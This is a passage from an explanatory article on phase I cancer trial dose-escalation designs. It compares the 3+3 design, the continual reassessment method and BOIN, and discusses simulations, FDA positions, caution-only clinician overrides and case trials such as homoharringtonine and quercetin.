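The limit matters more if the trial begins with optimistic assumptions. Suppose the sponsor had persuaded everyone to give the milder curve a starting weight of 60%, the expected one 30% and the harsher one 10%. After the same nine results, the estimated risks would be 13% at 3 mg/kg and 33% at 5 mg/kg, and the plain CRM would recommend 5 mg/kg. Overdose control would still bar that dose, because the chance that its risk was above a third would be 34%.

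Overdose control can slow a trial. With equal starting weights, if none of six patients had a DLT at the first two doses, the plain CRM would move up to 5 mg/kg. Overdose control would hold the trial at 3 mg/kg because the chance that 5 mg/kg was too toxic would still be 31%.

Many designs also include simpler precautions. The original CRM gave the first patient the dose the team guessed was the MTD, but many teams now start lower. In Viola, a trial of two leukaemia drugs, the team guessed that the fourth of seven doses was the MTD and started at the third. Some designs also forbid skipping untested doses. Wheeler and colleagues describe a trial of the leukaemia drug homoharringtonine in which the model recommended going from the lowest of five doses straight to the highest, and the investigators refused.

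Another safeguard is coherence, which means that the patient treated after a DLT doesn't get a higher dose. The 3+3 design is coherent because it raises the dose only after three patients in a row without a DLT. Most versions of the CRM are also coherent, but Wheeler and colleagues advise checking this in simulations. A committee can still break the principle, as happened in a trial of the cancer drug rViscumin after reviewers reclassified an earlier DLT.

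### BOIN: a model reduced to two limits

The CRM needs a statistician to update the model after every cohort. With model-assisted designs, the statistician does the calculations beforehand and gives the investigators a table. These designs include mTPI, whose decisions some ethics committees resisted, and the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), which Suyu Liu and Ying Yuan published in 2015. Gao, Fernandes and Klein examined BOIN's mathematics for the FDA in *Statistical Review and Evaluation*.

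BOIN compares three possible values for the toxicity risk at the current dose. With a target of 30%, these are 18% (dose too weak), 30% (on target) and 42% (too toxic). The outer values are the design's defaults, 0.6 and 1.4 times the target. BOIN treats the three as equally likely at the outset and sets its limits for changing the dose to minimize the chance of a wrong decision. The dose goes up when the results are more likely under a risk of 18% than 30%, and down when they are more likely under 42% than 30%.

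If m of n patients have DLTs, the probability of that sequence of results at a risk of p is pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. The lower limit is the DLT rate at which 18% and 30% explain the results equally well:

0.18ᵐ × 0.82ⁿ⁻ᵐ = 0.30ᵐ × 0.70ⁿ⁻ᵐ

Taking logarithms and solving for m/n gives

m/n = ln(0.82/0.70) ÷ [ln(0.82/0.70) + ln(0.30/0.18)] = 0.158 ÷ 0.669 ≈ 0.236

The upper limit comes from the same calculation with 42% in place of 18%:

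m/n = ln(0.70/0.58) ÷ [ln(0.70/0.58) + ln(0.42/0.30)] = 0.188 ÷ 0.525 ≈ 0.359

The dose goes up if the DLT rate at the current dose is 0.236 or less, goes down if the rate is above 0.359, and otherwise stays the same. The number of patients cancels out, so the same two limits apply throughout the trial.

| Patients treated at the dose | Up | Same dose | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 DLTs | 1 | 2 or more |
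| 6 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| 9 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| 12 | 0 to 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |

Two DLTs among six patients end the escalation under the 3+3 design. Under BOIN, the observed rate of 0.333 lies between the limits, so the next cohort gets the same dose. The probability of these results is 0.0146 if the true risk is 18%, 0.0216 if it is 30% and 0.0200 if it is 42%. The 30% target fits best, but only slightly better than the toxic value of 42%. This is a good reason to treat more patients before deciding, although the dose those patients receive may be too toxic.

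The i3+3 design with a 30% target also keeps the same dose when two of six patients have dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), so the difference from the 3+3 design is mainly due to the target. If the target is 25%, BOIN's limits for raising and lowering the dose fall to 0.197 and 0.298. BOIN then lowers the dose after two DLTs in six patients, or after one in three, when even the 3+3 design would repeat the dose.

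BOIN has a looser form of coherence than the CRM. It never moves up while the DLT rate at the current dose is above the target, but it can move up right after a DLT. For example, if a trial returns to a dose at which none of six patients had a DLT, and one of the next three patients has a DLT, the rate is one in nine and BOIN recommends moving up.

Gao and colleagues found technical errors in the published derivation and sent the designers three rounds of comments. The original rule lowered the dose when the rate was at or above the upper limit, and one correction changed this to only above it. For a 30% target, the correction makes no practical difference because the limit is 0.3585, and no realistic number of patients gives exactly that rate.

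### How the designs have performed

Most of the evidence comes from simulations. A statistician chooses a true DLT risk for each dose, has a computer draw each patient's outcome at random, follows the design to the end, and repeats this thousands of times. The statistician knows the right answer and can therefore count how often the design finds it. Wheeler and colleagues recommend simulating a separate scenario for each dose being the MTD, one in which every dose is too toxic, and one in which every dose is too weak.

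Love, Brown and colleagues reviewed this literature in *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* (2017). Across dose-toxicity curves of different shapes, model-based designs chose the right dose more often than the 3+3 design and treated fewer patients at doses well above or below the target. In one comparison, the CRM reached its recommended MTD after a median of three to four fewer patients. Model-based designs also did better when the simulated doctors misjudged which adverse events the drug had caused.

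The advantage seems to shrink or disappear in trials with few doses. Hinsley (2019), in *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, simulated trials of three doses and at most 18 patients, with 10,000 trials in each of six scenarios. The 3+3 design found the correct MTD in 45.7% of trials on average. The CRM's average ranged from 36.1% to 49.3%, depending on the starting assumptions and cohort size. Its results in individual scenarios ranged from 9.7% to 92.2%, and were better when the starting assumptions were closer to the truth. The antibody trial also has three doses, so the CRM's good performance there may not be typical.

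Starting guesses have mattered less elsewhere. James, Symeonides and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models*, describe their earlier reanalysis of a trial of the cancer drug AZD3514. They tried the CRM with six different sets of starting guesses, called skeletons, and every version assigned fewer patients to weak or toxic doses than the 3+3 design did.

The models are harder to evaluate in completed trials, because nobody knows the true MTD. *Adaptive dose-finding studies* (Iasonos and O'Quigley, 2014) reviewed 53 cancer trials that used the CRM or one of its variants. The average trial enrolled 25 to 35 patients over two years and tested five doses. On average, 18% of patients had a DLT, 39% received the dose declared the MTD at the end of the trial, and 74% received that dose or one immediately above or below it. The average DLT rate at doses above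 the MTD was 36%. These results are reassuring about safety, but the review had no comparison group of 3+3 trials, and one of its two authors invented the CRM.

*Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) compared designs across 84 first-in-human trials of cancer drugs aimed at particular molecular pathways. Some of the trials used 3+3 or CRM, and many used accelerated titration, a rule-based method that raises the dose quickly until toxicity appears.

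| | 3+3 | Accelerated titration | Modified CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 41 | 35 | 6 |
| Patients below the MTD, mean per trial | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| Patients above the MTD, mean per trial | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| MTD as a multiple of the starting dose, mean | 9 | 22 | 30 |

The CRM trials exposed fewer than half as many patients to doses above the MTD, even though they started further below it. But there were only six, and Le Tourneau and colleagues describe their conclusions as hypothesis-generating. They also suspect that teams chose faster designs when animal studies had shown a wide gap between useful and harmful doses. If so, some of the difference would come from the drugs rather than the designs.

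Another way to compare designs is to apply them to the same patients. In *Would the Recommended Dose Have Been Different Using Novel Dose-Finding Designs?*, Silva, Yap and colleagues (2021) drew 60 published trials at random and kept the 22 that had followed the 3+3 design closely, found an MTD, reported their toxicity data and tested at least three doses. They then applied the CRM and BOIN to the published results, with a target toxicity rate of 25%. The CRM selected the same MTD as the original trial in twelve cases, one dose higher in nine and one dose lower in one. BOIN selected the same MTD in fourteen cases and one dose higher in eight.

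In eight trials, both newer designs selected a higher dose than the 3+3 design had. In five of these, that higher dose had caused exactly two DLTs in six patients, just enough to rule out a dose under the 3+3 design. In one of the five, a trial of EZN-2208, none of the twelve patients at the first four doses had a DLT but two of six did at the fifth, so the published MTD was the fourth dose. Both newer designs selected the fifth because its 33% DLT rate was closer to a 25% target than the fourth dose's 0%.

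Silva and colleagues also re-ran each trial from the start, letting the newer designs assign the doses. This often required simulating patient results, which made up about half of the CRM's toxicity data and a quarter of BOIN's. The designs again usually chose a higher dose in about 36% of the trials.

Whether a higher dose is better depends on the trial's target dose. If patients benefit most from the largest dose they can tolerate, the 3+3 design often leaves them with too little. But many newer drugs work as well below the maximum tolerated dose, and a sponsor that wants a high dose could welcome model-based designs for the wrong reason. Thall, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Current issues in dose-finding designs* that conventional early trials can't reliably find doses that are both safe and effective. Estimating toxicity more accurately solves only part of that problem.

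### Slow uptake and the position of US regulators

The simulations have persuaded statisticians more than the people who run trials. Four reviews of published early trials, mostly or entirely in cancer, show how slowly the use of models has grown:

| Trials published | Share using a model |
|---|---|
| 1991–2006 | 1.6% |
| 2008–2014 | 5.4% |
| 2014–2019 | 7%, plus 1% model-assisted |
| 2020–2022 | About 10% |

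In *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, Li, Zhou and Yan (2024) found that 74% of trials still used the 3+3 design. Love and colleagues had reported that many leading drug companies used models routinely, and urged universities to catch up, but Li and colleagues found no significant difference in design between industry and academic trials. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that count-based designs are still widely used, although it calls early trials the most successful application of Bayesian methods so far.

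Love and colleagues asked 200 investigators, statisticians and other trial staff what was preventing wider use of models, and 79 replied. The most common answers were a lack of training (57%), lead investigators' preference for the 3+3 design (53%) and too few resources to design a study before it was funded (50%). More than a fifth believed regulators preferred the 3+3 design.

In December 2021, the FDA declared the Bayesian optimal interval (BOIN) design "fit-for-purpose" for finding a maximum tolerated dose in its *Determination Letter*. The decision covers only the version that starts by assuming a dose's toxicity risk is equally likely to be below, at or above the target. The FDA warned that BOIN may estimate risks poorly if toxicity appears late or doesn't rise steadily with the dose, as can happen with drug combinations. It also said sponsors could still use other designs.

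FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a non-binding draft, lists the CRM, the BLRM, BOIN and mTPI among the designs for finding an MTD, without ranking them. In this draft, as in its 2024 guidance on cancer doses, the agency questions whether sponsors should look for the MTD when the drug acts on a specific target. A US sponsor may therefore use a model but doesn't have to, and must be ready to explain why the MTD is the right goal.

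### Where choices enter

A model can make a decision look more objective than it is. In the antibody example, optimistic starting weights turned a recommendation to stay at the same dose into one to move up. Wheeler and colleagues point out that the starting guesses matter less as results accumulate, and that a CRM with a simple curve will eventually settle on a reliable MTD. But an early trial may end after 20 or 30 patients, and the starting guesses still strongly influence the doses given to the first few cohorts.

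Designers can give up some of this freedom by using a formula to produce the skeleton. In one such method, they specify only the target, the number of doses, the dose they expect to be the MTD, and the range around the target in which its risk may fall, such as 20 to 30% for a 25% target. This leaves a sponsor fewer numbers to adjust in its own favour, although the sponsor can still be optimistic about which dose is the MTD.

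The target DLT rate can matter even more. When Silva and colleagues raised it from 25% to 30%, the number of trials in which the CRM chose a higher dose than the published MTD rose from nine to sixteen of 22. In a trial of AZD4877, the CRM chose a dose at which both treated patients had had DLTs, because so many patients at lower doses had had none. Silva and colleagues therefore recommend a 25% target. A sponsor's choice between two ordinary-looking targets could determine whether later patients get a dose like the one in the AZD4877 trial.

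The probability at which a trial stops is harder to judge by eye. Suppose the designers initially treat every possible risk as equally likely, and two of the first three patients at the lowest dose have DLTs. The probability that the dose's risk exceeds 30% is then 92%. A trial with a 90% limit would stop at that point, but one with a 95% limit would stop only if all three patients had DLTs.

Wheeler and colleagues suggest a limit of about 90% as a starting point, but trials adapt it. The Viola trial would stop if there was more than a 72% chance that the risk at the lowest dose was at least 10% above the target. The statisticians worked out this rule with the clinicians, who wanted the trial to stop after an unexpected number of DLTs at that dose.

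A sponsor must fix all these numbers before the trial, as it does the counts in a 3+3 protocol, but they are harder for an outsider to challenge. Most ethics committee members can form a view on two DLTs in six patients, but few can say whether a 72% limit is lenient. The simulation report should help them, provided it covers the scenarios where the design does badly.

### Listing the recommendations in advance

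Before the next few cohorts receive the drug, a statistician can list every dose the model would recommend after each possible result in those cohorts. These lists, called dose transition pathways, address much of clinicians' frequent complaint that a model is a "black box" that recommends doses for reasons they can't follow.

A cohort of three can have zero, one, two or three DLTs, so two cohorts can have sixteen different sequences of results. For the antibody trial with equal starting weights, no skipped doses and no overdose control, they fit into four rows:

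| DLTs in the first cohort, at 1 mg/kg | DLTs in the second cohort | Dose for the third cohort |
|---|---|---|
| None | None, at 3 mg/kg | 5 mg/kg |
| None | One, at 3 mg/kg | 3 mg/kg |
| None | Two or three, at 3 mg/kg | 1 mg/kg |
| One or more | Any number, at 1 mg/kg | 1 mg/kg |

A doctor can read this table without knowing any statistics, and the last row should alarm her. Even if all six patients had DLTs at 1 mg/kg, the model would recommend giving that dose to three more, because the harshest of the three curves puts the risk at that dose at only 30% and no result can push the estimate higher. The design needs a harsher curve, a separate stopping rule for the lowest dose, or both. Wheeler and colleagues say the pathways can reveal problems such as failure to stop despite excessive toxicity at low doses, and the Viola team used the pathways to design its trial.

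The pathways also make a model easier to audit. An inspector with the list and the DLT counts can check each recommendation, much as with a 3+3 table. A complete list soon becomes unwieldy, since three cohorts have 64 possible sequences and six have 4,096. Teams therefore usually list the pathways for only the next few cohorts and update the list as the trial goes on.

Clinicians can overrule the model in the procedure that Wheeler and colleagues describe, although some also worry that such models won't let them. The statistician reports the recommended dose and the estimated risk at every dose. The safety review committee then decides whether to follow the recommendation or choose another dose, taking into account adverse events that don't count as DLTs.

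## The case for clinical judgment, and for letting it only add caution

Even people who design statistical models want doctors to be able to overrule the models. Van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues use a version of the continual reassessment method (CRM) for treatments whose side effects can take months to appear. In *Practicalities in running early-phase trials* (2020), they write that the model's recommendation should "never be followed blindly", because simulations can't cover everything that might happen in a trial.

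### Harm that the protocol didn't foresee

In their example, from lung cancer, patients who have chemotherapy and radiotherapy together often develop severe difficulty swallowing. Because this happens even without a new drug, trials usually leave it out of the definition of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). If every patient at one dose developed it, the dose might well be too high, but a count or model based on DLTs would not include those cases.

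Milder reactions can also form a pattern. Suppose five of the six patients given 3 mg/kg in the imaginary antibody trial had moderate diarrhoea. None of these reactions would be a DLT, so the 3+3 design would still move up to 5 mg/kg, the dose at which one patient had diarrhoea that no treatment controlled. A doctor who had seen the five patients might have expected that reaction. Coates and colleagues count moderate reactions in their template for this reason, but most cancer protocols don't.

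Some harm appears too late to inform the decision to escalate. In radiotherapy trials it can take more than six months to appear, and in CHARIOT, a trial in oesophageal cancer, investigators monitor each patient for DLTs for 24 weeks. The model used there includes patients who are still being monitored, and gives one who is halfway through without a DLT half the weight of one who has completed the period. It can therefore recommend a higher dose while many patients are still at risk. Van Werkhoven and colleagues note that investigators decline to escalate more often with this model than with the ordinary CRM.

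Sometimes a protocol covers a case but classifies it questionably. *Practical recommendations for implementing a Bayesian adaptive phase I design* (Ewings, Saunders and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of the Covid-19 drug molnupiravir in which one participant took only two of the ten planned doses, for reasons other than a DLT. Under the protocol, this participant counted as having tolerated the dose, which could make the drug look safer than it was. The statisticians ran the model with the participant counted as having no DLT, counted as having one, and left out. The results barely differed, but the team could check this only because it had noticed the problem.

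A statistician could reply that the model should use more of the data. Nizzardo, Genetti and Pergher (2024), in *Enhancing Dose Selection in Phase I Cancer Trials*, do this with milder events. Clinicians report the milder events that make them expect DLTs at higher doses, and the more they report, the higher the model's estimates of DLT risk. In simulations, the change made the design less likely to select a toxic dose and no less accurate at finding the right one. This handles milder reactions well, but it still depends on clinicians to decide which events are ominous, and it can't use kinds of evidence that nobody defined beforehand, such as a death in another company's trial of a similar drug.

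### The doctor's duty of care

Under good clinical practice, a qualified doctor is responsible for each participant's medical care. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research, also makes doctors and other researchers responsible for protecting participants, even when participants have consented. A doctor who injures a participant with a dose she believed was dangerous can hardly defend herself by saying the dose-escalation table allowed it, so she needs the power to refuse to give it.

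This is a strong argument for letting her withhold a dose from her own patient, but a weaker one about the next cohort, whose members may be at other hospitals under other doctors. It also gives her little reason to exceed the approved dose. An oncologist may believe that a higher dose is a dying patient's only chance, but in an early trial nobody yet knows whether the higher dose works, and the approved limits exist partly to protect patients from doctors who act on that hope.

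### The homoharringtonine trial

The published record of the homoharringtonine trial in leukaemia, mentioned earlier, is detailed enough to show what the override achieved. In *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine (ssHHT)*, Lévy, Zohar and colleagues (2006) report on 18 patients with advanced disease who received the drug for nine days. The planned doses were 0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 6 mg/m² a day, and the target was a 33% risk of a DLT. The team used the CRM and treated three patients at a time.

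| Cohort | Dose given (mg/m²) | DLTs | Estimated risk at 3 mg | Estimated risk at 5 mg | Estimated risk at 6 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | – | – | 15% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 of 3 | 0.6% | 3.5% | 11% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 of 3 | 19% | 39% | 55% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 of 3 | 19% | 38% | 54% |
| 4 | 5 | 0 of 3 | 11% | 27% | 45% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 of 3 | 12% | 29% | 46% |
| 6 | 5 | 2 of 3 | 17% | 36% | 53% |

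After the first cohort, the model recommended 6 mg, a twelvefold increase, because its estimate for that dose, 11%, was the closest to 33%. The investigators refused "for ethical reasons" and gave 3 mg, which was still a sixfold increase. One of the next three patients developed very high blood sugar and fell into a coma. The model then recommended 5 mg, and the remaining twelve patients received it. Four of them had DLTs, including a life-threatening fungal infection of the lungs, and the team declared 5 mg the maximum tolerated dose (MTD).

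Nobody received 6 mg, so its true risk is unknown. If the final estimate of 53% is about right, three patients at 6 mg would have had 1.6 DLTs on average, compared with 0.5 at 3 mg, so the override spared roughly one patient a DLT.

Under the override, three patients received less than the dose the team eventually chose. This may have mattered to them, because the only patients whose disease went into remission or returned to an earlier phase were three of the twelve who received 5 mg. But the alternative was 6 mg, and the override probably didn't delay the trial. With the model settings that Wheeler and colleagues give, two DLTs among three patients at 6 mg would have brought the next cohort down to 5 mg, the dose it received anyway, while one DLT would have kept the trial at 6 mg.

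The investigators were right to distrust the 11% estimate. It had fallen from 50% because three patients tolerated a dose one-twelfth the size, and a single DLT raised it to 55%. With the same settings, the model also gave about a 40% probability that the risk at 6 mg was above the target, so overdose control with the usual 25% limit would have barred that dose. A ban on skipping untested doses would have barred it too, although the next patients would then have received only 1 mg. This weakens the trial as evidence for judgment, because a careful designer could have prevented the recommendation. But neither rule was in place, and the investigators caught the problem.

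A 3+3 design would probably have done worse than the model and the investigators together. Wheeler and colleagues estimate that nine patients would have been treated below 5 mg instead of six. The number could be twelve, because one patient's coma would have required the team to repeat 3 mg. And if the first six patients at 5 mg had fared as they did in the real trial, with one DLT among them, the next three would have received 6 mg.

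### Clinical and statistical prediction

One good override doesn't show that doctors improve on formulas in general, and a large body of research suggests that they usually don't. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed twenty studies of forecasts of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. Statistical formulas consistently did better than skilled people. Clinical psychologists reacted with "hostility and disbelief", according to Daniel Kahneman, whom *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* quotes.

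Later reviews reached similar conclusions from more evidence. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, reviewed nearly 100 studies and found that the formula equalled or beat the clinician in almost all of them. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47% of these, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The formulas' average advantage was small, with an effect size of 0.12 according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*.

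The formulas' record is less impressive within medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 31 studies that compared doctors with statistical rules for diagnosing conditions such as blood clots, fractures and appendicitis. In 36 of 46 comparisons, the doctors and the rule missed a similar proportion of cases. The rule missed more in eight and fewer in two, and in those two it also flagged more people for further tests. Most of the studies had weaknesses, some of which probably favoured the rules.

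*Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology* reports that cancer doctors' intuitive estimates of how long patients in palliative care will live are mostly inaccurate and tend to be too optimistic. Doctors with the same optimism about a new drug would be too willing to raise the dose.

The usual defence of judgment is that people notice rare, decisive facts. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are so rare. Trouble swallowing in every patient at one dose is a similar fact. But Dawes and his colleagues warned that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula see too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones. They suggested that clinicians might do better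 by overruling less often.

These findings may apply less well to dose-escalation trials. The formulas in the studies typically came from many past cases with known outcomes. A first-in-human trial has no such cases, and its model often starts from guesses by the same clinicians whose judgment it is supposed to improve on. Meehl also compared people and formulas that had the same information, whereas a safety review committee sees much more than the number of DLTs.

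Stopping a trial also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. A doctor may agree with a model's estimate of a 30% risk and still reject its recommendation about whether to continue. Sanders and colleagues suspect that the differences they found arose mainly because doctors and rules used different cutoffs between sick and healthy. The research gives good reason to let a model estimate the risk and to avoid frequent overrides, but it can't determine how much risk a trial should accept.

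### Overrides that may only add caution

If people overrule formulas too often, a protocol can allow overrides in only one direction. Under a caution-only override, the committee or the doctor may hold the dose, lower it or stop the trial, but may not go above what the rule allows. Coates and colleagues, who are themselves investigators, think an experienced physician should be able to override an approved rule that seems too lax in the circumstances. They add that "the opposite does not apply", so a physician who is less cautious than the rule must still follow it.

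Their template reflects this. After a moderate reaction that isn't serious, the investigator decides whether the volunteer gets another dose, but after a severe one, dosing "will be discontinued".

A model-based protocol can do the same by separating the doses it permits from the dose it recommends. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* (Mozgunov, Jaki and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of a trial of two cancer drugs with 20 possible combinations of dose and schedule. The model first excludes any combination with at least a 25% probability of a DLT risk above 35%. Further limits prevent large jumps and, after any DLT in the latest cohort, any increase in the dose of either drug. The model then suggests one of the remaining combinations, but the committee may choose another from the permitted set, including a higher one.

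Mozgunov and colleagues simulated what happens when the committee uses this freedom. Across 20 scenarios, the share of trials that found the best combination fell from 39% to 36%. The share that chose an overly toxic one also fell, from 21% to 18%, and the share that chose an acceptable one stayed at 68%. The simulated committee had no information beyond what was in the model, because a computer made its choices at random, with better odds for combinations that the model rated highly. The result is therefore a rough measure of how departures from the model affect trials when they aren't based on extra information. Real committees could do better if they know something useful, or worse if their departures always go in the same direction.

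Not every protocol restricts the committee like this. In the molnupiravir trial, the committee could choose whatever dose it thought most appropriate. Ewings and colleagues note only that departing from the model's recommendation changes how well the design performs. The model can continue from any dose the committee picks.

A caution-only override keeps most of the benefit of judgment because most unforeseen facts that matter urgently are bad news. In the examples above, widespread swallowing trouble, a run of moderate diarrhoea, incomplete follow-up and a participant who missed most of her doses are reasons to wait. The investigators in the leukaemia trial used this kind of override when they were uneasy about a twelvefold increase.

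New data are sometimes reassuring, and the rule may then be too strict. Coates and colleagues describe rules for an immune-stimulating cancer drug under which a volunteer had to stop at the first mild sign of cytokine release syndrome, a potentially life-threatening immune reaction, but could continue with mild flu-like symptoms. Doctors may be unable to tell the two apart that early, so such a rule could end a trial over minor symptoms. They propose rewriting the rule around the patient's overall condition and sending the regulator the new human data that justify the change. This takes longer than a committee vote, but a mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than an injury.

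### What the extra caution costs

Each unnecessary hold adds a cohort. In the imaginary antibody trial, that means another 28 days of observation and three more patients at a dose that may be too low to help them. If the committee needlessly held two of a trial's eight dose increases, the trial would need six more patients and eight more weeks, not counting recruitment. Holds can also lead to results that a simple rule doesn't cover. The 3+3 design doesn't specify what to do after two DLTs among nine patients, whereas i3+3 and the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) do.

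Permanently stopping at too low a dose is worse, because every later patient may receive too little and a useful drug may fail in large trials as a result. The mistake is also hard to discover, because a committee that stops too early never sees that patients would have tolerated more, whereas one that goes too high sees the DLTs within weeks. Over several trials, this difference could easily make committee members more cautious than the evidence warrants.

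Caution also accumulates when several people add it separately. Nizzardo and colleagues report criticism that overdose control is already "excessively conservative" and often leads to doses too low to work. If the sponsor's statisticians choose a strict limit and the committee then holds the dose below it, the trial may end far from its stated target. A protocol could reduce this problem by setting the limit at the risk actually accepted in the trial and requiring the committee to give a written reason and a review date for each hold.

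These costs are smaller for the many newer drugs that work about as well below the MTD.

### Stopping boundaries in late-phase trials

Late-phase trials, which compare a treatment with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people, give their committees more freedom. An independent data monitoring committee reviews the results several times during the trial, and each analysis raises the chance of a false positive. If two treatments are equally good, five analyses at the usual 5% significance level give a 14% chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once. Protocols therefore set stricter boundaries for early analyses. Under the widely used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries with five analyses, the first requires a p-value below about 0.000005 and the last below about 0.04.

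Statisticians often call these boundaries guidelines, because each covers a single outcome, such as deaths, while the committee also has to consider side effects, missing data and results from other trials. The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial in men who had survived a heart attack, shows why committees want room for judgment. At several early looks, men taking clofibrate had died less often than men taking a placebo, and the difference was significant at the conventional level. The committee let the trial continue, and by the end the death rates were almost identical.

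The latitude isn't equal in both directions, however. Stopping for benefit before the results cross the boundary increases the risk of approving a useless drug, but continuing after they cross it does not. A committee may also stop for harm without waiting for the results to cross a boundary. Statisticians commonly calculate a trial's error rates on the assumption that the committee will ignore any boundary for futility, the point at which success looks unlikely, so continuing past it doesn't invalidate those rates. In each case, the committee may depart from the plan where doing so leaves the main protection intact, much as a caution-only override lets reviewers hold a dose but not raise it.

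This freedom can still harm patients on placebo, who go without the better treatment while a committee waits for more evidence of a benefit that turns out to be real. Late-phase committees are also independent, and the sponsor usually doesn't see the interim comparison, whereas the sponsor staff and investigators on a safety review committee know every result. Trust in late-phase committees is therefore a poor argument for letting a safety review committee go beyond what its own rule allows.

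## Whether trials follow the rules they wrote

The arguments for fixed counts, models and caution-only overrides all assume that the people running a trial follow the protocol. There is little evidence on how often committees ignore their rules, but the record of one old cancer trial is detailed enough to check each decision against the protocol.

### The quercetin trial

Quercetin is a plant compound that blocks several enzymes involved in cell growth. *Phase I clinical trial of the flavonoid quercetin* (Ferry, Smith and colleagues, 1996) reports infusing it into cancer patients at doses from 60 to 1,700 mg/m². *Designing and evaluating dose-escalation studies made easy* (Pallmann, Wan and colleagues, 2019) lists the doses of all 52 patients in order and compares them with the 3+3 design. The team had planned up to 18 cohorts of three patients and would accept a 20% risk of kidney damage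 of grade 2 or worse.

The first seven cohorts took the dose up to 945 mg/m². After that, the trial repeatedly departed from 3+3 logic:

| What the team did | What the 3+3 design would have done | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the dose to 1,400 for cohort 8, after a DLT in cohort 7 at 945 | Repeated 945 | Less cautious |
| Kept cohort 12 at 1,400, after DLTs in cohorts 10 and 11 | Lowered the dose | Less cautious |
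| Lowered the dose to 945 for cohort 13, after no DLTs in cohort 12 | Not lowered the dose | More cautious |
| Raised the dose to 945 for cohort 18, after a DLT in cohort 17 at 630 | Repeated 630 | Less cautious |
| Put four patients in cohort 12 | Used three | More data than planned |
| Put two patients in each of cohorts 16, 17 and 18 | Used three | Less data than planned |

The increase after cohort 7 is the hardest to defend. Three more patients at 945 would have shown whether the DLT was bad luck. Instead, the investigators raised the dose to 1,400 and then to 1,700, where dose-limiting kidney damage occurred. Pallmann and colleagues call 1,700 clearly too high and think their own model-based design would probably never have reached it. Given the results of the first seven cohorts, the design recommended staying at 945. But they had also set their software never to raise the dose straight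 after a DLT, so that rule, rather than the model, may explain the recommendation.

Keeping cohort 12 at 1,400 was more defensible than it looks. Ferry and colleagues counted two patients with kidney damage at that dose in the whole trial, so cohorts 10 and 11 probably had one each. Together with cohort 8, that would make two DLTs among nine patients, or 22%, close to the 20% the team had agreed to accept. BOIN with a 20% target would also have repeated the dose, because 22% falls between its limits of 15.7% and 23.8%.

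The abstract of the original report explains only one of the six departures. After two of ten evaluable patients at 1,400 had kidney damage, one of them at grade 4, the team treated others at 945, which was in effect a caution-only override. Lowering the dose after a cohort without DLTs makes sense if reviewers consider everyone who has had that dose rather than only the latest cohort.

The abstract doesn't set out an escalation rule. Pallmann and colleagues describe a "3 + 3-type design" with "spontaneous modifications", but the protocol may have allowed some of these. The trial also tested two schedules, with infusions every three weeks at first and later weekly infusions for some patients, including eight of the 13 at 1,400 and six of the 14 at 945. Starting a new schedule is a good reason to repeat a dose or step back, but that reason isn't visible when all 52 patients are listed in a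 single sequence. The decisions departed from the 3+3 design but may not have breached the trial's own protocol.

Published accounts also disagree about which dose the trial supports. Ferry and colleagues recommended 1,400 for later trials. The reanalysis supports 945, and Pallmann and colleagues write that the original team chose 945 too, which contradicts the original paper's abstract. Mulholland, Ferry and colleagues, in *Preclinical and clinical study of QC12, a water soluble prodrug of quercetin*, give the MTD as 1,700. Differing definitions may explain part of the disagreement, because some researchers use "MTD" for the dose at which DLTs appear and recommend the dose below it.

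The observed rates of kidney damage were nearly the same at the two lower doses, 21% at 945 (three of 14 patients) and 20% at 1,400 (two of ten). The second figure leaves out three patients whom the team treated at 1,400 but did not consider evaluable. Including them would put the rate between 15%, if none had kidney damage, and 38%, if all three did.

Pallmann and colleagues argue that the 3+3 design cannot guide a trial after departures like these, because it has no rule for a cohort of two or four. A model can still recommend the next dose from whatever data the trial has collected. This is a practical advantage, but it also makes departures easier, because a committee that overrules the model still gets a new recommendation after the next cohort, and the calculation does not penalise it for ignoring the last one.

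### Cohorts of the wrong size

Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics*, reviewed 102 dose-escalation trials from three cancer journals. Only 45 reported the size of each cohort, and ten of those kept to the planned size throughout. In the 45 trials, 85 of 331 cohorts (26%) had up to four patients more or three fewer than planned. None of the trials reported how or why these sizes changed.

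Investigators can have innocent reasons for departing from a trial's written rules. Suppose three patients join a cohort on days 1, 7 and 15, each needs 28 days of observation, and on day 38 the third turns out not to be evaluable. Replacing her would add at least four weeks, so investigators often make the dosing decision from the other two patients' results. They may also enlarge a cohort as a precaution because the cause of a severe event is unclear or milder reactions are accumulating.

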